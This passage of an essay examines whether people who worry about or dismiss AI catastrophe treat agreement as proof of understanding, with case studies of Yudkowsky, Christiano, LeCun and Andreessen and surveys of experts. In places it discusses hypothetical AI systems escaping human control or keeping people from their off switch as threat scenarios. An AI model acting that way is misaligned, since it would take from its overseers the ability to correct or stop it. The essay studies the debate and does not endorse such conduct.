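Christiano proposes settling the matter with predictions. If twenty years of experience have given Yudkowsky better intuitions about AI, he should predict better than people who lack them. Christiano is willing to predict the answers to any questions that Yudkowsky thinks would provide a test, or to supply the questions himself, and he expects to do slightly better. Where nobody can test an intuition against events, he thinks people should rely on arguments. He gives the example of two mathematicians who have each proved many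 similar theorems but have opposite hunches about a new one. Neither can settle the question by citing his experience, so they have to look for a proof.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to compare because the two may disagree mostly about the last stage of AI development. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions always seem to be about some later stage, which makes his record impossible to assess. Yudkowsky could reply that if the danger appears only when systems become very capable, their views won't predict different things until then. Predictions about the next few years would then be some evidence of each man's general judgment, but not much evidence of who is right about catastrophe. Even so, a track record that doesn't exist yet can't be a reason to rank one of them above the other.

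Wei Dai is a harder case for point 41 than Christiano. He is a computer engineer who has written about these questions for decades, and he commented under Yudkowsky's list that until recently he had been consistently more pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In 2004 and again in 2011, he argued against MIRI's attempt to build a safe AI. His own list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), began as about twenty causes that he wrote down in a couple of hours, including too little time for safety work, wrongly specified goals, and systems that seem safe until conditions change. He called it "somewhat similar" to Yudkowsky's, but it also covers philosophical mistakes and the misuse of AI by the people who control it. He asked readers whether he had missed anything important. Over the next two years he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped maintain the list, added more items, crediting several to the readers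 who suggested them.

Dai therefore comes as close as anyone to having noticed the problem early and unprompted. Yet he put the chance of a good outcome nearer to 20% than to 1%, moving between 10% and 30% with his mood. He attributed the difference to a disagreement with Yudkowsky about training a powerful system purely by having it imitate human words. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard and probably impossible, because words are only the surface of thought. Dai thinks it might work, and that a responsible company could then use such a system to speed up safety research. He points out that children learn to think largely through other people's words. They may be able to do this only because their genes supply some essential ingredient, or they may be using a general method of imitation that engineers could match. Dai didn't know how to rule out the second possibility, and asked Yudkowsky to explain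 how if he knew.

Christiano has put the risk of humanity losing control in this way nearer to 20% than to 99.99%. In terms of odds, someone at 99% thinks catastrophe is 99 times as likely as survival, Dai thinks it is about four times as likely, and Christiano, at 20%, thinks it is a quarter as likely, though the outcomes they have in mind are not quite the same. Someone at 99% therefore differs from Dai by a factor of about 25, more than the factor of 16 between Dai and Christiano. All of them know the arguments and are on the alarmed side. Anyone who equates understanding with seeing how bad things are would have to specify which of these figures a person needs to reach.

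In a later comment, Dai says that reality is close to the most pessimistic end of what he had expected, and that one of his main puzzles is why philosophers who publish estimates of the risk still put it at around 10%. He clearly thinks they should have raised their estimates, but by calling this a puzzle, he leaves open the possibility that they know something he doesn't.

A reader who later reviewed Christiano's post wrote that most people working on the problem held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, both at the time and since. This is one person's impression, not a count, but people who dismiss the risk have no motive to invent it, since it describes disagreement among people who all take the risk seriously.

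### Addressing a wider public

Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* for people who already knew the arguments. In March 2023 he told a much larger audience, in *TIME*, that many "researchers steeped in these issues", himself included, expected a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky's wording is not circular, because a dissenter can become steeped in the issues through years of reading and research, and the word "many" leaves room for steeped researchers who expect something else, as Christiano does. But the magazine's readers could not know how many of those there were. If thirty of a hundred steeped researchers expected extinction and seventy did not, Yudkowsky's sentence would be true, but a reader would probably still conclude that the people who know most about AI expect it to kill everyone. The group is also likely to lean towards alarm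 for a reason unrelated to who is right, since people who find an argument weak when they first hear it rarely spend years on it.

In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, wrote *AI Risk Skepticism*, a paper about people who doubt the danger. He sorts their scepticism into types, looks for its root causes, draws parallels with scepticism about other scientific findings, and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. The sorting helps critics check whether their objections appear and whether anyone has answered them. The parallels are less fair, because people who deny that smoking causes cancer reject something that scientists established by studying smokers, whereas the catastrophe claim is a forecast about machines that nobody has built. It makes sense to ask what causes a belief once you have shown that it is false. Before then,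 a dismissive author could write the same paper about the root causes of alarm and how to reduce it, without teaching readers anything about AI.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research to alchemy. They argue that people who propose to make a superhuman AI safe have hopes and recipes but nothing like a mature engineering science. This is a fair reason to trust reassuring experts less, because it doesn't depend on what the experts conclude. It should then also lower our trust in alarmed experts, who work in the same immature field. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that you don't need a finished chemistry to predict that an alchemist will fail to make gold. That is a good reply if success is as narrow a target as they think, which Christiano disputes.

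### An opponent who had heard the arguments

In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that some large AI organisations are led by people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety", and gives Facebook AI Research, which Yann LeCun founded, as an example. In the comments, one person doubted that every developer would listen if the makers of a safe AI explained their method. The commenter said that LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, were leaders who had held "spectacularly stupid" views on the risk for decades despite plenty of exposure to good counterarguments.

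The commenter's point required only that LeCun disagree, whether or not his views were stupid, since a developer who rejects your safety method for excellent reasons has still rejected it. But the remark that LeCun had been exposed to the arguments is useful because it rules out the simplest version of "they do not understand the problem", that he had never heard them, and it comes from someone on the alarmed side with no wish to flatter him.

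One commenter in the thread had spoken to LeCun briefly and asked others not to try, expecting that they would annoy him and fail to put their arguments in a way he'd find helpful. Another said that MIRI staff had also talked to him, and that one of them came away impressed by his clear thinking and his sensible, detailed models of related topics. This commenter was therefore surprised that things had not gone better. Someone else recalled that LeCun had publicly debated instrumental convergence with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Instrumental convergence is one of the two theses that Yudkowsky expects his readers to recognize as true.

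These commenters attribute LeCun's dissent to stupidity or to the way people had presented the arguments to him. Naive realism predicts both explanations. Nobody in these exchanges suggests that LeCun might have weighed the same arguments and reasonably reached a different conclusion. People may have phrased the arguments badly, but if LeCun could state the case for alarm in terms that Yudkowsky accepted, bad phrasing would no longer explain his dissent.

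The good impression he made on a member of MIRI's staff is evidence that Christensen's rule allows, since it came from topics other than the catastrophe claim. His disagreement should therefore make the commenter less confident in that claim, as well as surprised. In the earlier example, a denial from a researcher rated at 0.70 lowered a credence of 0.90 to 0.79. If her rating had been 0.90, the credence would have fallen to 0.73, and the rating only to 0.82. The more highly you rate someone before they disagree with you, the more you should doubt your own view rather than their expertise.

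One commenter thought that progress was possible as long as LeCun was still interested in arguing, and that people should worry when he stopped. LeCun was still arguing in Seoul four years later.

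## How people dismissive of AI risk have tied understanding to agreement

One of Yudkowsky's commenters called Yann LeCun's views on AI risk stupid, and LeCun has an equally low opinion of many people on the alarmed side. He and others who share that opinion have mostly expressed it in interviews, essays and social media posts, where speakers rarely say what they would accept as understanding. A reader has to infer the standard from context and then ask whether an alarmed person could meet it.

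### Ridicule without a test

In June 2023, soon after Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, LeCun told the BBC that it was "just preposterously ridiculous" to think a superintelligent AI would escape our control. Mogg's *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* also reports LeCun's view that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Even a very advanced system would run in a data centre with an off switch, he said, and "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

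Someone worried about AI risk can dispute both points. A system with a task has some reason to keep people away from its off switch, and a company might build an unsafe system because its competitors are about to. But in this remark, probably his best known on the question, LeCun was calling the claim ridiculous, not the people who defend it. The remark does not tie understanding to agreement, because you can think a claim is ridiculous and still think its defenders know their subject.

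The same is true of his answer the following year, "complete B.S.", when the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether AI would become clever enough to threaten humanity. According to TechSpot, he then listed what he thinks language models lack, including persistent memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called much of the talk of extinction "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023)). She may be wrong, but anyone who produced a grounded analysis and was still alarmed would have answered her criticism.

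At the Paris event where he spoke to the BBC, LeCun came closer to describing the people who worry about AI. He said they were anxious because they found it hard to imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said, because nobody had invented one.

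### People who "have no idea"

LeCun took the comparison further in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*. He said anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". He said the many people who say AI is unsafe "are naive" and "have no idea". He described safety as a complicated engineering problem that nobody has begun to solve because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system.

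This is a fair standard if having an idea means knowing some engineering, and if LeCun also applies it to people who know no engineering and feel calm about AI. Alarmed people can meet it, as Hinton and Bengio do. LeCun next said that these two "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe". He had thought about the problem for years, and he believed engineers could solve it by hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

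"Cannot imagine" sets a higher standard than knowing how AI works. To meet it, a person must see how future systems could be made safe, and people who see this will usually be less alarmed. But they may still disagree with LeCun. A researcher could think that his design would work but doubt that competing companies would adopt it. Or she could describe the design accurately and argue that a clever system would find loopholes in its guardrails, as people do in laws. She would then have imagined his solution and rejected it. Yudkowsky's "notice" has the same problem in the other direction.

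LeCun's premise also limits what his own expertise can show. If nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system, nobody has experience making one safe, so his confidence is a forecast, as Hinton's worry is. *TIME*'s editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Engineers survived to learn from each crash, but Yudkowsky says that might not happen with the first critical failure of a superhuman AI. LeCun may be right that AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes, but that argument is about AI rather than about who is naive.

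Later in the same interview, LeCun treated Hinton quite differently, as an informed man who had reached a different estimate. When *TIME* asked why the two of them disagreed, LeCun said, "Geoff believes LLMs [large language models] are smarter than I believe they are," and added that Hinton was a little more optimistic that they would lead to human-level AI. He also thought Hinton was wrong to expect an intelligent machine to want control. In LeCun's view, the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and orangutans, which are clever and solitary, do not need it. Hinton can answer that his argument relies on subgoals, not on a desire to dominate.

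Evidence can also change that estimate. In 2023 LeCun called language models an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he still said that today's AI mostly replays what people already know, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. That exception should bring the two men's estimates of language models a little closer, though LeCun still thinks that understanding the physical world will require a different kind of system.

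LeCun was once a dissenter himself. According to *TIME*, people mocked his idea of modelling neural networks on the brain for decades. Most ideas that experts mock for decades are probably wrong, so this history is weak evidence about whether his present opinions are right. But anyone who judged competence by agreement with the field would have dismissed one of the people who later transformed it.

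### What AI is

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes closer to saying that alarmed people don't know what AI is. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it credits AI with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that AI is mathematics, code and computers, and that it has no goals or wants because evolution never prepared it to fight for survival. He says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

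Someone can agree with Andreessen that AI is code, that it isn't alive and that it never evolved, and still expect it to be dangerous. A chess program isn't alive either, but it works steadily towards checkmate and will take your queen whether or not you say that it "wants" to win. Hinton's carbon-dioxide example needs only a system that works towards a result, so Hinton isn't making the mistake that Andreessen describes, which would be like insisting that a three-year-old is an adult.

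Someone alarmed about AI would find it harder to accept one part of the description at the start of Andreessen's essay, that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If he means today's systems, she can largely agree, because she worries about later ones. If he means that human control is part of what AI is, then nobody who accepts the catastrophe claim knows what AI is. That would be a persuasive definition of the kind Stevenson described, and it would be circular. Andreessen doesn't say which he means. His conclusion about the future needs the second reading, and his only support for that reading is the comparison with other technology.

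### The people who should really know

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by surveying the Fellows of the AAAI, a professional association. The AAAI gives the title for significant contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. In September 2016 he reported in *MIT Technology Review* that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity. The Fellows were a good choice of experts, since an alarmed researcher could be a Fellow as easily as a dismissive one.

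According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association wrote to 193 Fellows, and 80 replied. Etzioni's one question was when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined it in his book about its dangers.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
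| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell write that he inferred that people who answered "more than 25 years" could not be worried, because he considered that "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell was one of the 54 people who gave that answer, and he was worried enough to co-write the reply. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that experts put too little probability on late dates.

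Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" had ruled out danger from superintelligence. Any of the other 60 may have been worried, so the survey is consistent with anywhere from one alarmed respondent (Russell) to 60, three quarters of those who replied.

Dafoe and Russell cite a survey in which Bostrom did ask the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. This doesn't show that most of them took the catastrophe claim seriously, because the figure combines extinction with much milder harms.

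Etzioni kept alarmed experts in his count but recorded them as unworried. This was not a circular discount, but it led readers to believe that few experts were alarmed, just as removing those experts would have. The mistake was easier to correct than a circular discount because he had published his question and the possible answers, so Dafoe and Russell could point to the exact step that failed.

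They also remind readers that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had pointed to the risks. Lists of names like this were already common in the debate. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered a list by the writer Ramez Naam with a counter-list. The blogger said he included only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements in support of extreme risk or a near-term singularity. These criteria excluded anyone dismissive of the risk, so the list can't show how common alarm was. It can refute the claim that no serious AI researcher is alarmed, though one name would be enough for that.

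In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He wrote that he still differed from Dafoe and Russell on many details, but that "time will tell". He also told Inverse that malevolent AI is "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, though he thought it neither urgent nor imminent. He could disagree with alarmed experts about dates and priorities without calling them ignorant.

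### When the inventors are worried

When Hinton and Bengio warned about AI in 2023, nobody could plausibly say that they didn't know how neural networks worked. Critics who had relied on that charge against other people worried about AI could either admit that informed people disagree or find some other fault in the two men. LeCun did some of both in *TIME*.

Andreessen says that belief in killer AI is a category error, then concedes that some believers are "actual innovators of the technology". He doesn't explain how people could so badly misunderstand something they helped to invent. Instead, he says their position isn't scientific because they can't say what would falsify it. Then he questions their motives, which he says he normally wouldn't do.

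He offers three explanations for the warnings about AI risk. He says that people who build AI and warn about it are exaggerating their own importance, and he quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He says that professional safety researchers warn because someone pays them to, and that AI risk has become a cult that has attracted some real industry experts along with other people.

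Some of Andreessen's criticism is reasonable. People who predict a catastrophe should say beforehand what they expect to see, and their opponents should say what would make them worry. A salary can bias a researcher, just as a stake in AI companies can bias an investor like Andreessen. He acknowledges that impugning motives isn't enough, but his three explanations for dissent cover almost everyone who disagrees with him. Under these explanations, a dissenter who helped invent the technology wants credit, one who studies its risks is in it for the money, and one who does neither has joined a cult. He adds that the cult is obvious to "everyone in the Bay Area", but many of its supposed members live there and presumably disagree, so he is counting only the people who agree with him.

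None of these charges is circular by itself. The reasoning becomes circular when a critic picks a new charge for each dissenter. Suppose 40 qualified people accept the catastrophe claim and 40 reject it. Suppose also that three complaints, such as a financial interest, a gap in credentials, or a circle of like-minded friends, each apply to half the people on each side, independently of the others. A critic who applies all three to everyone disqualifies seven people in eight, leaving 5 on each side. If he rejects the claim and applies the complaints only to people who disagree with him, he is left with 40 who reject it and 5 who accept it.

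Everything he said about the 35 people he disqualified would be true. But with five complaints to choose from, he could expect only about one dissenter to remain. The lopsided result is therefore no better evidence than the unanimity of the speaker who excluded dissenters by definition. A critic alarmed about AI risk can do the same by disqualifying people for their stock options, their lack of philosophy courses or their Silicon Valley social circles.

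### LeCun's explanations of Amodei

While he still worked at Meta, LeCun wrote on the social network Threads that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was "a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'". The Decoder reports that LeCun thought Amodei's warnings could only mean that Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought nobody else could be trusted with AI.

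At least one other explanation is possible. Someone may fear a technology and still build it because he expects others to build it anyway and to take less care. This reasoning may be self-serving or mistaken, but a person can believe it honestly and without thinking himself uniquely enlightened.

When Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used AI, LeCun told a worried American senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune). Regulatory capture is when established companies bend the rules in their own favour, in this case by getting legislators to restrict open-source models. In May 2026 he advised people not to listen to CEOs, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). That October he told Forlini that saying AI could kill us all was "the worst marketing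 campaign you can possibly imagine", and that Amodei was "completely deluded".

These charges are partly compatible. A warning could damage the whole industry's reputation and still help one company by bringing in rules that burden its smaller rivals. LeCun says he worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). But it is hard to see how the same warnings could be a sales pitch in May and terrible marketing in October. And if Amodei is deluded, he sincerely believes in the danger and doesn't need a commercial motive to talk about it.

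An accusation of being deluded is also harder to answer than one of being paid. Amodei could publish his finances, but it isn't clear what would convince LeCun that Amodei was sane, short of Amodei dropping the claim. As grounds, LeCun cited Amodei's supposed closeness to effective altruism and his sister's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of one of the movement's main funders. Amodei denies being an adherent. Even if he were one, that might show where he first heard the arguments, but not whether they are any good.

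LeCun also told Forlini that effective altruists in AI companies suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. Forlini mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at these companies, and at the British government's AI Security Institute, have sought counselling because they fear that their work could do serious harm. Distress can impair judgment, as drink impaired that of Elga's weather forecaster. But people who think that their work might kill everyone will be distressed whether they are right or not, so discounting everyone who is frightened would mean discounting most of the people who sincerely believe this.

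Some of his complaints in these interviews are fair. In the May interview, which was mostly about jobs, he told people to listen to economists instead of CEOs (Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). An economist can be as pessimistic about jobs as any CEO, so this advice doesn't favor his own view. He also told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. That is a good reason to be wary of early dates, whether the person giving them is frightened or excited. In October he said that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, and had given it as a main reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". The two disagree about the danger, so they probably aren't judging the companies' understanding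 of cybersecurity by whether the companies share their conclusions.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic.

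According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics quickly suspected regulatory capture and virtue signalling, thought the signatories naive about China, and objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. None of these criticisms is about whether the signatories know how AI models work. Naivety about China is a fair charge, since training models teaches you nothing about Chinese policy and people with any view of AI can be naive about it. The signatories had already answered the last objection by writing in their statement that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

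The people who complained of regulatory capture in 2026 may never have called anyone ignorant, so their complaints don't show that the dismissive side switched from alleging ignorance to alleging ulterior motives once insiders became alarmed. You can only show that a critic changed his criterion by comparing what the same person said before and after, as you can with Andreessen. The suspicion of regulatory capture also fits some signatories better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, but Meta declined to comment for Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and Google did not immediately respond. Senior people at Meta and Google had signed anyway.

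The alarmed side can also misuse the letter, whose signatories did not endorse the catastrophe claim. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the signatory Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who sees a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse. Another signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thinks that with even moderate prudence things will probably go extraordinarily well. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Counting all of them as experts who expect a catastrophe would repeat Etzioni's mistake of treating people's answers to one question as their answers to another.

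The employees who did not sign are no better evidence for the other side. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division DeepMind, or 4% overall. Presumably some of the other 96% disagreed, while others had not seen the letter or preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees, and it is hard to believe that they were five times as likely to understand AI. Worried people may choose to work at Anthropic, or colleagues there may have persuaded each other, and in either case the company's 546 signatures are not independent opinions.

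### Where the evidence is thinner

In the invented conversation, the dismissive colleague said that the engineer would stop worrying if he understood what the systems were. Public statements that go as far as hers are harder to find than you might expect. In his 2026 interviews, LeCun gives reasons for his denials and attacks people's motives and sanity, but he doesn't say that anyone who knows how the models work knows that they are harmless. People may well say this often in conversation, or in posts that journalists don't quote. The closest statement in print is Andreessen's description of AI, which is circular on only one of its two readings.

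Yudkowsky wrote down what makes someone his peer and defended his document in the comments, so readers can hold him to his exact words. LeCun was mostly answering reporters, who shorten interviews and prefer the rudest sentences, and *TIME* says it condensed and edited his answers. Yudkowsky's point 41 can be read as a considered definition, but it would be unfair to read LeCun's "they have no idea" that way. Most of the examples on each side come from one or two famous people, who may not be typical.

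The same person often describes opponents both as disagreeing about a specific question and as failing to understand. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed about AI risk, writes that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress, much as LeCun attributed his disagreement with Hinton to Hinton's higher opinion of language models. In the same post, Mowshowitz says that people who are "AGI pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming, "understand we need at least moderate prudence", and that others have their heads in the sand. The first explanation gives opponents a question they can argue about, but in the second he only asks them to accept that AGI is coming.

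## Whether knowing the arguments leads AI experts to agree

People who say their critics don't understand the problem are sometimes predicting that anyone who studies it properly will come to agree with them. The alarmed side's version is that researchers who learn the arguments become worried, and the dismissive side's is that people who learn how the systems work stop worrying. Several studies since 2022 have produced evidence about these predictions.

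### What Field's survey measured

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of his 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. Field acknowledges that people who care about AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the results can't show how worried AI researchers are in general, though they could still show whether the worried ones know more.

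Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence, and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser, better informed and had longer to think). They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

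Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring the correlation shows that the two answers share only about 5% of their variation, so knowing how familiar a respondent was with the term would barely improve your guess about their opinion. Field nonetheless concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong.

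Some of the comparisons look more impressive. Of the people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, against 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the others. But the groups who knew these concepts contained fewer than thirty people each. And 29% is a lot of disagreement among people who say they know the main argument. They may understand it and still disagree, since instrumental convergence only concerns systems that have goals, and they may expect engineers not to build such systems.

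The survey's abstract misreports its best-known figure, stating that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So 37% knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About 43% said they had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means adjusting a model until its average error on the training examples is as small as possible. Most of them presumably do this in their work. Similarly, 51% of the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered this question and the one about the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% accepted something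 close to that idea though they had at most heard of the term.

It is also not always clear which respondents count as worried. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently hold both views by taking the risks seriously and thinking that other people exaggerate them.

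Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning. People worried about AI can therefore cite the survey as evidence that those who dismiss the risk haven't learned the arguments, while people who dismiss the risk can cite it as evidence that those who fear AI know less about how it works.

### Three ways to get the same correlation

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. If so, learning the arguments makes people worried. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if worry led people to learn the arguments.

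Suppose 200 out of 1,000 machine-learning researchers are worried about AI for reasons unconnected with the safety literature, such as their temperament or a conversation with a friend. 100 of them read the literature, as do 100 of the 800 who aren't worried, and nobody changes their mind. Half of the 200 readers are worried, compared with one in eight of the non-readers. A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and concern, even though the literature had persuaded no one.

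A third possibility is that something else leads people both to know the arguments and to worry about AI risk. Someone who applies for a fellowship in AI safety is probably already worried, and will pick up the vocabulary there. The safety researchers in Field's survey rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All the averages he reports for the safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

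Those seven alone could have produced most of the correlation. Their average on that statement was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity was unrelated to concern among the other eighty or so. Because the seven make up 8% of the sample, these differences would produce a correlation of about −0.2 (0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × −1.4). The figure of two standard deviations is a guess, but a modest one for people who work on the subject full time. Recalculating the correlation without the seven would show how much of it remains.

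The choice of terms makes the two alternative explanations more likely. Field took the safety terms from reviews of AI safety research, which are mostly written by people alarmed about AI risk, and "coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's own phrase. The list included nothing that dismissive people would expect a well-informed person to know, such as the record of earlier predictions that human-level AI was near. If you asked scientists whether they knew the astrological terms "trine" and "ascendant", the few who knew them well would probably take astrology more seriously than the rest. You would probably find the same pattern with the vocabulary of a sound subject. People tend to learn the language of subjects they believe in, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the beliefs are true.

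The dismissive side's finding has the same weakness. Knowing more machine learning might make people less worried, people who are less worried might be happier building the systems, or engineers might tend both to know more machine learning and to worry less. Much of the pattern could also come from seven safety researchers who had spent their time on things other than machine learning.

### Five minutes of reading and an hour of talk

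Field based the statements in his survey on interviews that Vael Gates conducted with about 100 AI experts in March 2022. Gates presented each expert with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then turned the leading ones into statements. The survey's list therefore partly consists of objections that experts raised just after hearing the arguments, such as that AGI is too far away to worry about or that we can always turn the system off.

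Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred material that was written for them by other machine-learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. A researcher who is unimpressed by a thought experiment may understand it well but not trust thought experiments as a guide to what machines will do.

Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect where the correlation can't. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three warned about powerful technology: one by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy on several technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements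 again. Their concern rose a little, but too little to distinguish from chance.

Field's explanation is that the experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached them, about 22 for each passage. An experiment that small could reliably detect only a large change, perhaps half a point or more on the five-point scale. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism. Some of the respondents who rejected what they had read also disputed a specific premise, rightly or wrongly. They objected to extending a trend line into the future, and one compared this to assuming that a computer would be as intelligent as a person once it had as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

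A longer event at Harvard in March 2026 did change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares spent 13 minutes summarising the case in his and Yudkowsky's book. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

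| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' response fits the alarmed side's prediction, but it shows only that Soares was persuasive. A good speaker can also persuade newcomers of false claims. After about an hour, mostly with one advocate, the people who had known a little raised their confidence in their own estimates by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to report a higher figure.

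Before the event, the people who knew more about the arguments were not significantly more worried than the others. Afterwards they were less worried than the others, with a correlation of −0.25. Field found the opposite, though the two audiences were very different. Everyone in the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who had read the arguments and lost interest probably would not have come.

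Eight of the ten self-described experts did not change their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares treat this as tentative, and suggest that experts may have got more out of Kestin's question about whether systems trained on human writing might be easier to align. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but Kestin and Soares deserve credit for reporting the result, since Soares would presumably have preferred the experts to agree with him. A simpler explanation for the eight unchanged estimates is that those experts had heard the arguments before. Somebody who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her mind on hearing it again, whether she began at 5% or at 95%.

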